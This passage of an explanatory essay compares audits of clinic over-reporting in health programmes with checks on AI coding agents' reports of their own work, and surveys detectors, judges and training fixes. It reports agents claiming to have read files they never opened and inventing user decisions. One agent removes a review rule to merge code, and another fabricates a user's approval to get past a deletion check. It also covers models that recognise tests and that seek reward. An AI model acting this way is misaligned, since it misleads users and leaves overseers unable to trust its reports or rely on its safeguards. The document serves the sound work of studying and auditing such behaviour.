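In 1.9% of sessions, the agent severely weakened a check on its own work without permission. One agent removed the rule that another person must approve changes, merged its code, and then restored the rule. The 1.9% rate depends heavily on who was in the sample, since a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases. That user's projects had unusually explicit review rules that an agent could break.

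### How people discovered particular false reports

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described one case in a Fortune article, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026). A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to check and correct. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but the user checked and found that it had opened only 11. The report's verification factor was 11/80, or 0.14. The account is second-hand and the user is unnamed, but agents repeatedly made the same kind of claim in OverclaimBench.

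In one of the SWE-chat sessions, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product and record the answers for other agents to follow. Its question tool was broken and returned no answer to any of its sixteen questions. For each one, the agent made up a specific choice, attributed it to the user, and saved it to the project as a settled decision. The user discovered this without opening the trace, because they had never been asked the questions. Similarly, a patient who never had an injection can tell that a clinic's record of it is false.

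Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a case inside the company. A safety check required the user's explicit approval before the agent could delete another computing job. Fable 5.1 passed the check by inventing a quotation from the user. Anthropic's automated monitoring, which reviews internal transcripts after the fact, found the discrepancy, and the record of the user's messages was enough to show that the quotation was false.

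In a smaller incident, Fable 5.1 was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It invented a user who had congratulated it, and reset the counter. Anyone who read the count later would have thought someone was responding to the alerts.

Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, the model worked around restrictions in ways like the invented approval. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can involve hundreds. If 0.01% of responses were affected and the cases were spread evenly, about 2% of tasks with 200 responses would contain one. The true share could be much smaller, since Anthropic's figure is an upper limit, but a rate per response can look far more reassuring than the corresponding rate per task.

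### What AI companies disclose

Reports of agents claiming actions they never took predate these systems. Smyth and colleagues cite an April 2025 investigation of OpenAI's o3 by the research organisation Transluce, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues), as evidence that models do this. Nolan reports that, in the same year, OpenAI acknowledged that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, in one case changing code that did not exist.

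Companies now discuss the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. They also quote the card for Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. These statements confirm that the companies have seen the behaviour, but not how often programmers should expect it.

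Anthropic's September 2026 card gives rates of false reports, though for training rather than customer use. In a training episode, a model attempts a task and receives a score. A classifier flagged episodes where the final self-report contradicted what the model had done. To compare models fairly, Anthropic used training tasks that the models had in common.

| Model | Episodes with a contradictory self-report |
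|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46% |
| More recent models | 0.16–0.30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |

The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so these rates are probably too low. They are still useful for comparing models, and they suggest that newer Claude models misreport training tasks less often than Opus 4.6 did. The rates are far below those in OverclaimBench, whose long reviews were designed to be demanding.

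Anthropic also scores models on what it calls false completion claims, where a model says a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. An investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions with each model, using simulated users and tools, and another model scored the results. Mythos 5.1 made such claims less often than its predecessors. Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the mixture of scenarios, so they cannot be used to estimate how often models make false claims in ordinary work either.

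Anthropic has since released a newer model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The user guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, covers turns that end before the work is done and how to prompt for final reports. Incomplete work and how agents describe it are evidently still practical concerns for users of the latest models.

### Why the true rate is unknown

Users can object only to false reports they notice. A broken button is easy to notice, but a claim to have read 221 files looks the same whether it is true or false. The study by Tang and colleagues therefore probably includes many false claims about whether something works and few about what the agent read or checked.

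False reports that drew no objection could greatly outnumber those that did. If programmers objected to half of all false reports, the roughly 3,640 episodes would imply about 7,300 false reports in those sessions. If they objected to a tenth, there would be about 36,000. Nobody has measured what share they object to. Programmers may also notice a false report and fix the problem themselves without telling the agent, which leaves no objection in the log.

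Checking transcripts avoids this dependence on users but relies on a model's judgement. GPT-5.4's labels for types of failure exactly matched those agreed by two experts in 84 of the 100 episodes that Tang and colleagues compared. Errors at that rate could noticeably raise or lower the 22.58% figure. Models from one company may also miss the same problems. Claude models produced about 95% of the labelled responses in SWE-chat, and the judge in the transcript study was also a Claude model, although a GPT model rechecked the severe cases. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show this bias, so Opus 5 apparently did not have it.

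Both methods also assume that the transcript is accurate, which is usually reasonable. But in the incident where agents experimented with tampering, Smyth and colleagues report clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

Companies have much more data but decide what to publish. Anthropic had an earlier model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of its alignment assessment with internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate, but noted that it described one incident found by an outside tester and covered two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed the outside parties' permission to describe those two, and that it considered both less concerning than the published incident. Readers cannot check that comparison. A count of published incidents also partly reflects each company's willingness to disclose them, and a company with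 better monitoring could look worse than one that rarely checks.

The programmers who shared their logs are unlikely to be typical either. Tang and colleagues point out that their sample favours early adopters and underrepresents private projects and work inside companies. Experienced programmers might catch more false reports than other users, or they might receive more because they give their agents harder tasks. The results also may not apply to agents that book travel or write legal summaries. Programmers can often check an agent's work by running the code, whereas a traveller may not discover a missing reservation until the day of the flight.

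Health programmes have the same gap, since no verification factor exists for the districts that Gavi's auditors could not reach. But the auditors chose districts at random elsewhere, so they could estimate how far their result might be from the true figure for the accessible areas. The published studies of coding agents have no comparable random sample. Collecting more volunteered logs would reduce the chance variation in their results, but would still leave out everyone who did not volunteer.

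## Why clinics and AI models misreport

A nurse who adds invented patients to a register knows that the programme pays for each one. An AI agent receives nothing for telling a user that it has read every file, and any incentive it has to misreport comes from reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, graders score the model's attempts at tasks, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

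| | Clinic worker | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a false report | The clinic and its staff, through bonuses, praise or less blame | Nobody is paid, but training reinforces the behaviour if it scores well |
| What earns the reward | A recorded service that passes verification | An output that the grader scores highly |
| What honest work costs | Time, travel and supplies | Computing time, and the risk of reaching a limit on steps or text |
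| What determines the chance of detection | How many records auditors check, and how | Whether the grader compares the report with the trace |
| Penalty | Lost payment, sometimes a fine or dismissal | A lower score |
| Learning from detection | Staff can change next month's report | The model changes only if developers train on the case |

Developers have a financial reason to discourage long work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that they train models to solve problems without using much computing power. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, described how this pressure developed. Human graders preferred long answers because they looked thorough, so models became wordy. Long answers cost more, so developers began to encourage brevity. If they push a model too far, it does less than the user asked. In April 2026, a director at the chip company AMD analysed nearly 7,000 Claude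 Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic blamed several programming problems, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

That could explain why an agent stops after 11 of 80 files. Explaining why it then reports finishing all 80 requires looking at how graders score the report.

### A grader that inspects one report in five

Suppose a model fails a task in training and can either admit it or claim success. The grader inspects 20% of reports and detects every false claim among them. It gives 0 for an admitted failure or a detected false claim, and 1 for any other claim of success. A false claim therefore scores 0.8 on average, while an admission scores 0.

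Training can turn this difference into a habit even if the model never reasons that lying raises its score. If the model attempts an impossible task ten times, claiming success in five attempts and admitting failure in the other five, the average score is about 0.4. Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the average. They would make the false claims more likely, because most of them scored above the average, and the admissions less likely.

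The developer can change the result by giving a score *h* for an honest admission, or by deducting a penalty *P* for a detected false claim. Admitting failure scores better on average if

*h* > 0.8 − 0.2 × *P*

Without a penalty, an admission has to earn more than 0.8. If an admission earns nothing, the penalty has to exceed 4. The same calculation for other inspection rates gives these minimum values:

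| Share of reports inspected | Admission score needed with no penalty | Penalty needed if an admission scores 0 | Penalty needed if an admission scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 19 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

This is the deterrence inequality for clinics with one addition, a reward for admitting failure. As with clinics, weaker checks require a larger penalty. If the grader recognised only 60% of the false claims it inspected, the required penalty in the table would rise from 4 to 7.3.

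A high score for admissions leaves little reason to attempt hard work. Suppose a full attempt at a task succeeds 70% of the time. If admissions score 0, attempting the task earns 0.7 more on average than giving up at once. If they score 0.85, it earns only 0.7 × (1 − 0.85), or about 0.1 more. A grader that also deducted 0.2 for long, expensive attempts would teach the model to give up.

Penalties preserve the reward for success, but a penalty that discourages outright lies may still encourage an agent to claim success when it is unsure. With a penalty of 5, a false claim earns −0.2 on average. An agent with a 20% chance of having succeeded would still expect 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.04, from claiming success, slightly more than the 0 for admitting failure. The penalty would have to reach 9 before no agent that had probably failed would expect to gain by claiming success.

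### What human graders rewarded

Before agents were in wide use, when people mostly graded written answers, researchers had already noticed that graders could reward the wrong thing. Smyth and colleagues cite several studies of this problem. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found that an assertive tone made answers seem more factual to human graders, even though it didn't make them more factual. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed that if graders see only part of what a model does, training on their feedback can teach the model to appear more successful than it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that such training can make a model more convincing without making it correspondingly more accurate.

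Many graders are now programs, which are less easily swayed by an impressive report. A program that runs an agent's code can check whether the code passes a test, but it may not check what the agent wrote about its work. Smyth and colleagues also point out that training often gives a single score to a whole attempt. If an agent fixes a bug and falsely adds that it read all the documentation, the high score for the fix also applies to the false claim. This can happen even if the grader has the full trace, unless it compares the report with the trace.

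### Training models to admit failure

OpenAI has changed these rewards in practice. Its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes how it tried to stop its coding agent Codex, which runs on a version of o3, from claiming to have finished impossible tasks. OpenAI created more such tasks for training, for instance by removing files the agent needed or by describing a different project from the one the agent had been given. The grader penalised results that did not match the agent's actions and rewarded correct statements about missing files, limitations and uncertainty. In the example's terms, OpenAI raised both *h* and *P*.

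On artificial test tasks of this kind, the share in which the agent correctly said it could not finish rose from 15% to 85%, but the test tasks resembled the training tasks. OpenAI also does not report how often the trained model wrongly declared a possible task impossible, an error that scoring admissions of failure generously would encourage.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This is the most direct statement from a developer that its graders caused false reports. The people who made this diagnosis could examine the graders, but they did not base it on a published experiment.

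The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI had introduced this training. In OverclaimBench, they were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, compared with 75% for the other nine models. One likely reason is that the reviews were tedious rather than impossible, and a model that has learned to report a missing file may not have learned to report that it stopped after 140 files. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so it may still have helped.

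OpenAI's own tests of these models gave mixed results. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new last reply to past ChatGPT conversations. It misrepresented whether it had finished its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in similar simulations of coding work inside the company, it took seriously unwanted actions more often. In one real case, it updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although according to its own reasoning this was false. OpenAI links overclaiming in coding to the model's overeagerness to finish.

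OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra misrepresented its coding work a quarter as often as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and failed to mention a missing search tool a tenth as often. OpenAI had selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates on those tasks would not apply to ordinary work. Its simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks is a better guide. In that simulation, minor misbehaviour, which includes overclaiming, fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%.

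Some of the improvement may come from Astra recognising tests. In that simulation, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41% to 51% of its own samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates like Astra's were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra suspected a test so often and the evaluators had so little time.

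OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty separately. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of that research, describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 to confess. Part of the time, the grader scored the model's answer as usual. The rest of the time, after answering, the model had to list the instructions its answer should have followed, say how well it had followed them, and note anything unclear. A reward model scored this confession.

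If the score for a confession has no effect on the score for the answer, the model loses no reward by admitting a failure. The same would be true of a clinic that could correct last month's figures without losing money. But somebody still has to check the confession, because a reward model without the trace cannot verify whether the agent opened a file, and might reward a confession that only sounds honest.

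### Three explanations for a false report

Rewards from graders are only one possible cause. An agent that claims to have read 240 files after opening one might do so for any of these reasons:

- It has learned to pursue the grader's approval, and expects a claim of completion to earn it.
- It learned on easy tasks, where it always finished the work, to end with a report of completion. It now does the same on long tasks, where it hasn't finished.
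- It has lost track of what it did.

In the second case, a model can misreport even if no grader ever rewarded a false report. Smyth and colleagues explain that if models always did the work they reported in training, no one could tell from the scores whether they were rewarded for finishing or for claiming to have finished. The difference would appear only when a user set a task that took a lot of work to finish.

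Losing track explains some false reports better than others. It could account for claims passed on from subagents or proofs approved from memory, but an agent is unlikely to mistake one file for 240. Losing track also doesn't fit the agents that noticed a broken tool in Guo and colleagues' tests and then concealed it.

Honest mistakes should sometimes lead an agent to report less work than it did, as when two clinics in Ghana reported fewer BCG doses than they gave. OverclaimBench cannot show whether this happens, because it put every complete review in the same category regardless of what the agent said about it.

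### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best evidence for the first explanation comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measured it by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changed too.

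The researchers took versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while the company's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the leaders preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no examples to imitate.

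It was important that the two preferences conflicted. When the researchers changed only one preference at a time in preliminary experiments, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please its developer.

The copies then took a coding test in which they had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish the task. The figures show how often they broke the promise.

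| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so chance cannot explain the late version's result. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which is closer to an agent misreporting its work because the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences.

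Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, models increasingly followed the grader rather than users, company leaders or European law. Training had a much smaller effect when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so the models had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general. The trend was clear on average across 14 tests but weak or uncertain on some of them.

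These were not the models that OpenAI released, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The invented documents also described dilemmas like those in the honesty tests, which could have made the grader's preference unusually easy to recall. Breaking a promise is also different from falsely claiming to have read a file. The study shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose honesty depends heavily on what it predicts the grader will prefer, but not how many of the false reports in OverclaimBench have that cause.

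A model's written reasoning can also provide evidence. OpenAI has published an excerpt in which a model considers which survey answer would maximise its reward and writes that it wants to pass. But reasoning does not always match the report that follows. In some tests with broken tools, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that it would disclose the problem, then presented unverified work as finished.

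### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results. The predictions in this table are inferences from the explanations, not findings.

| Experiment | Pursuing approval | Habit from easy tasks | Losing track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convince the model that graders compare reports with traces | Far fewer false claims | Little change | Little change |
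| Give the agent a list of the files it opened just before it reports | Little change, unless the list suggests an inspection | Little change | Far fewer false claims |
| Train only on easy tasks, with a grader that catches every false claim, then test on long ones | Few false claims | Many false claims | Errors in both directions |

The first experiment would extend the method of Højmark and colleagues from promises to final reports. A simple instruction in the prompt would be less informative because a model might treat it as part of a test, as Højmark and colleagues saw models do when a prompt stated the grader's preference openly. The third experiment is the most expensive but would best distinguish a habit from a response to past rewards.

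The evidence favours a mixture of explanations. Smyth and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the most cheating on its hardest tasks. Both approval-seeking and a habit from easy tasks would produce that pattern. In both cases, part of the remedy is for developers to include long tasks in training and score the report against the trace. If agents have lost track of their work, better records would help more than different scores.

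### How far the comparison with clinics goes

Clinics and agents are most alike when doing the work honestly becomes laborious but claiming to have done it stays easy. An agent with hundreds of unread files has a backlog much like that of Pakistan's health workers late in the week, though there is no comparable evidence that models procrastinate. However, Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained on short tasks stopped early even when they had more steps available.

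The analogy with better-paid items is weaker, because overreporting seemed to rise with price in Zimbabwe's circumcision programme but not in Benin. The experiment with o3 gives clearer evidence than either case, because the researchers changed what the model believed about the reward and kept the task the same. Trials of pay per visit in Pakistan and Sierra Leone showed that rewarding completion is not always harmful. But workers there could respond by making or recording real visits, and an agent can do the equivalent only if it can do the task.

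Guo and colleagues compare agents to employees who hide failures from a superior to protect their image or avoid punishment. The comparison describes the behaviour well but is a poor guide to deterring it, because an agent has no wage or career to lose. A nurse who loses her bonus in March can report more carefully in April, but a model caught in a false claim may apologise and then repeat it to the next user. Audits of everyday work therefore do not deter a model as they might deter a clinic, unless developers use the results in training or the model has already learned to behave differently when it expects a check.

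The other large difference is that many users run copies of the same model. Most Zambian clinics never overreported, so auditors could concentrate on the rest. Copies of a model differ only in their tasks and instructions, so auditors cannot separate honest copies from dishonest ones. A badly designed grader can affect every user at once. A developer can also correct the problem for every user at once by replacing the model in a day, while a health ministry cannot retrain all its nurses that quickly.

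Retraining may not remove the cause, though. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model trained against a particular misbehaviour might only learn what graders reward in that setting. Clinic staff in Burkina Faso adapted in a similar way when they stopped filling whole pages of the register with one pen. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Smyth and colleagues, standard safety training removed misbehaviour from chat-like tests but not from tests of agents. To find out whether honesty training has worked, a developer therefore has to test the model on kinds of tasks that the training did not include.

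## Which health audit methods work on agent reports

Companies that build or use AI agents could borrow most of the checks that health programmes run on clinics, but no study appears to have applied a health programme's audit protocol to agents' reports. The nearest precedent, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), compares audits of AI systems with other inspection schemes, including US checks on clinical trial data and nursing homes, but does not cover agents' reports of their own work. The pairings in this table are therefore inferences, although researchers have tested several of the checks under other names.

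| Health method | Closest check on an agent's report |
|---|---|
| Recount | Compare each claim with the trace |
| Triangulation | Inspect the end state, or run tests the agent did not write |
| Patient tracing | Repeat a sample of the work, or ask the people it affected |
| Counter-verification | Have people recheck some of an automated judge's verdicts |
| Risk-based sampling | Check more of the reports that look likely to be false |
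| Penalty | Return the report, withhold payment or restrict the agent |

### Comparing claims with the trace

An agent's work is easier to recount than a clinic's. Many health units in the Gavi audits had lost some of their records, whereas a harness normally keeps the whole trace. A program can also read every trace, so auditors don't have to rely on a sample, such as four districts chosen to represent a country. However, the trace is an independent record only if the agent can't alter it.

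*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative trial of this method. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions, and took one report from each where possible. Of the 435 reports about the agent's own work, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. The 37% rate is far higher than the 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling, mainly because Yang and colleagues counted every unsupported claim, however minor.

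They then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim and look for support in the trace. They tested it on 2,356 claims they had already labelled by hand. For comparison, they gave the same model the same traces and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Result | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims caught | 87% | 60% |
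| Flags that were correct | 91% | 79% |

At these rates, FaithDetector caught about 421 of 484 bad claims and wrongly flagged about 42 of 1,872 sound ones. The team that built the detector also wrote the labels, so the test would not reveal errors shared by the detector and the labels.

An auditor needs to check that a successful action in the trace is the one the agent claimed, not just a similar one. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result in the trace was for the previous version of the code.

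Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a program that only checks whether a reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files accepts 87–95% of numbers taken from the wrong experiment. Their stricter program also checks whether the surrounding text identifies the right experiment. Human labellers agreed with it on 78 of the 85 numbers it accepted, but it accepted only about a quarter of all the numbers, and the labellers could trace most of the rest. The program's rejection of a number is therefore not evidence of fabrication, just as failing to find a patient is not.

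Luo and colleagues measured how much the trace helps an auditor. They prepared 800 test cases from the work of AI research agents. Half of the cases contained a flaw, such as training on the test data, and the researchers had planted some of these flaws. With only the finished paper, an AI auditor caught 47% of the flaws and raised false alarms on 44% of the sound cases, which is little better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 78% of the flaws, and false alarms fell to 30%.

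A 30% false-alarm rate would still be a serious problem. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a flaw, the auditor would catch 78 and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so more than three in four flags would be mistaken.

Long traces make it hard for a person to settle such cases. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that turns a trace into a map, so that a reviewer can start from a claim and follow links to the files, commands and tests behind it. In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to a software library, passed its tests, then noticed an unhandled case, fixed it and tested again. The agent mentioned one passing run in its final status, while the map showed which test covered which behaviour. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers catch more false claims with the tool. A model draws the links and can get them wrong, so reviewers still need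 to open the original records.

Even a perfect comparison of an agent's report with its trace establishes only what the agent did. The trace can show that the agent opened a contract, but not whether it understood the clause that mattered.

### Checking the end state and running independent tests

Household surveys were useful for checking clinics' reports because the clinics had not produced the survey data. An agent's report can similarly be checked against a database, a live website or a set of tests that the agent does not control.

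Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, give an example of an error that only an outside source would reveal. They gave agents chemistry questions and tools for looking up the energies of molecules, and set each tool call to have a 15% chance of returning a wrong result. The agents used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether they had. A final report that quoted such a value would match the trace, so a recount would miss the error.

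Tests that the agent writes or chooses are weaker evidence. In another session studied by Yang and colleagues, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, which the user noticed because the page for the requested change still showed conflicts.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a procedure that avoids some of this. The tests and a list of required features are fixed before an agent writes the program. A separate agent, which has not seen the first agent's conversation, then runs the program and either accepts it or returns it with a list of faults. This separation resembles the Gujarat rule that barred the colleges doing the rechecks from auditing the plants, although two copies of the same model may still miss the same faults.

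Good results do not guarantee accurate reports. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) found that models were systematically overconfident about the solutions they proposed in a search where every proposal received an exact score. Keeping the best proposals improved the search but did not select for accurate reports.

With an end-state check, a program can immediately inspect the result of a single agent run, whereas surveys are slow and rarely describe a single clinic. But somebody must first define the correct result, which is easy for a refund and hard for a strategy memo. Reading a file also doesn't change the end state, so this check could not have caught the agents that falsely claimed to have read every file.

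### Repeating the work and asking the people affected

An auditor can repeat an agent's work by replaying the recorded actions or by setting the same task again. Replaying works well when nothing outside the agent has changed. Adeniji and colleagues replayed every tool call in 10,881 traces, using the same random seeds, and got the same output each time. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes a similar check for agents that search a fixed collection of documents. On the open web, a fare that an agent found on Monday may be gone by Tuesday, so a different result would not show that the agent's report was false.

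Repeating the task is even less exact, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Adeniji and colleagues had two models answer some arithmetic questions twice under identical conditions. One model was right both times or wrong both times on 99% of the questions, but the other on only 92%. If a repeat fails, the original report may still be true, just as a visit may have happened even if the patient does not remember it. An auditor therefore needs several repeats before drawing a conclusion about one report.

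Repeating a whole task takes about as much work as doing it the first time, so auditors can repeat only a sample of tasks. Repeating only the step on which a claim depends, such as rerunning the one test that the agent said had passed, often takes less work. Another agent can do some of this work. Scientists who used the research system in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had audit agents find the code behind a result and reproduce that result from stored records.

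Some tasks also involve someone who, like a patient, can confirm or deny the agent's claims. A customer knows whether a refund arrived, and a manager knows whether she gave the approval that an agent quotes.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes the closest published procedure, an audit of what an AI companion called Lita told people about itself. The researchers compared Lita's statements with users' judgements, its stored logs and its source code, and classed each statement as supported, contradicted or unresolved. They included the logs because users may believe a statement even when the mechanism it describes never ran. Users often cannot observe what the agent did, so asking them is less reliable than asking a mother about an injection.

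Complaints provide some of this evidence without any interviews. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Even with the complaint, the admission and the trace, they could not establish exactly what was wrong with 56 of them. Sorting out a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user, and the median case involved about six minutes of recorded agent activity. However, when an agent claims to have read or checked something, usually nobody outside the run knows whether it did, so there is no equivalent of an interview.

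### Checking the automated judge

A company with thousands of agent reports a day will probably use another model to verify them, and that model needs checking too. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which monitored agents handling real transactions, recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing. A flag rate of zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of how many defects there are.

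Advani tested five judge models with several kinds of instruction on the customer-service runs and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

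FaithDetector did much better than Advani's judges, but it used a newer model, checked claims one at a time and worked on coding sessions. Advani's judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, gave one verdict on a whole conversation. Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same reports, so a company can't assume that either result applies to its own judge and has to test that judge on a sample of its own reports.

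The human check can also be hard to interpret. In an arithmetic test where a calculator sometimes gave wrong answers, Adeniji and colleagues used a program to label whether each agent had rechecked its work. One of the researchers reviewed the labels and agreed with the program on 67 of 81 traces, or 83%. But the reviewer found real rechecking in only six traces, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer on 75, or 93%.

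The published counts also imply that the reviewer accepted only 4 of the 16 traces that the program had labelled as rechecked. The program counted any repeated calculation, including those by agents stuck in a loop. Agreement between the reviewer and the program, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was only 0.29. The reviewer had chosen the traces and could see the automatic labels, but two other people who labelled a random sample without seeing those labels also had a kappa of 0.29 with each other. Because people disagreed this much about what counts as checking, a company needs a clearer definition before it measures any judge.

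It also matters that the judge is independent of the models it scores. In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) scored five models with a single judge that was one of the five, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Using a judge from a different company would remove the most obvious conflict. A company could also test the judge by mixing in reports already known to be accurate or to contain errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a verification provider that tested its own instrument this way, using planted faults and 60 clean cases. The instrument wrongly flagged none of the clean cases. The method should also work for auditing agent reports, although the results do not carry over because that instrument did not audit agents.

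### Predicting which reports are false

Risk-based sampling needs a quick way to tell which reports deserve a closer look. Advani trained a small program on the words in customer-service runs. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs were false successes. If 70 of 1,000 runs were false successes, an auditor would find about 50 of them by checking the 100 flagged runs, compared with about seven by checking 100 runs at random.

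Advani contrasts the 72% with 13% for the best AI judge, but that comparison exaggerates the difference because the two were tested on sets with different shares of false successes. The published figures imply that about 7% of the program's test runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. When half the runs are false successes, flagging a tenth of all runs can find at most about a fifth of them. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the share of false successes. The program's AUROC was about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, and the judge's was 0.64.

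How long such a predictor stays useful depends on what changes.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Other model families, same benchmark | A new model family | 0.91 |
| Airline or retail tasks | The other of the two | 0.69 |
| Runs by 2024 models | Runs by 2026 models | 0.73 |

The first row suggests that a predictor can remain useful when the model changes. The last row suggests that it may not, although the benchmark also changed between 2024 and 2026. The program relies on wording, which changes when developers retrain a model. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the program's verdict changed in 20–25% of cases. On a new type of task, labelling 50 to 100 new examples of each kind restored much of the accuracy.

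Unlike clinic staff, every agent can change overnight when a developer updates the model. After each update, an auditor should therefore treat the predictor as untested and return to random checks until there are new labels.

Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to estimate, during a task, whether the final report would be misleading. Averaged over three small open models, its AUROC was 0.086 higher than the best AI judge's. A developer could use this method, but outside auditors of a commercial model could not, because they lack access to its internal activity. The classifier would probably need retraining for the next version of the model.

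### What could replace fines and error margins

Health programmes accept small discrepancies because two honest people often count the same papers differently. Software that counts opened files gets the same answer every time, so the count needs no margin of error. A margin could even be harmful, because the one file an agent skipped may contain the only serious defect. An agent that reports opening 40 files but opens 39 has a verification factor of 0.98, which would satisfy any health programme.

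It makes more sense to check a claim more thoroughly when more depends on it, as Yang and colleagues recommend. In one of their sessions, an agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. In another, it said that a set of merged changes included a fix, but the team had merged those changes more than an hour before the fix existed. The first mistake is a nuisance, while the second could leave a team relying on code it does not have.

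The simplest substitute for a fine is to return the report to the agent before the user sees it. Xu and colleagues automated this. When their classifier flagged a high risk, the system prompted the agent to check its claims against the evidence and revise them. Misleading reports fell by 41% on average.

A buyer can also make payment depend on evidence. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a clearing system for agents' commercial transactions that grades each piece of evidence and records who produced and signed it. The seller chooses some of the evidence, so the buyer would have to specify what the seller must submit. Otherwise, the seller could omit failed tests.

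Developers can also use audit results as scores in training, but Yang and colleagues warn that a model may then learn to evade the detector. They also point out that a model could avoid false claims by claiming very little. To detect this, they suggest writing an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report on the same piece of work. A good grader would give the work the same score each time and give the accurate report the highest score for reporting.

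### An audit of 1,000 reports

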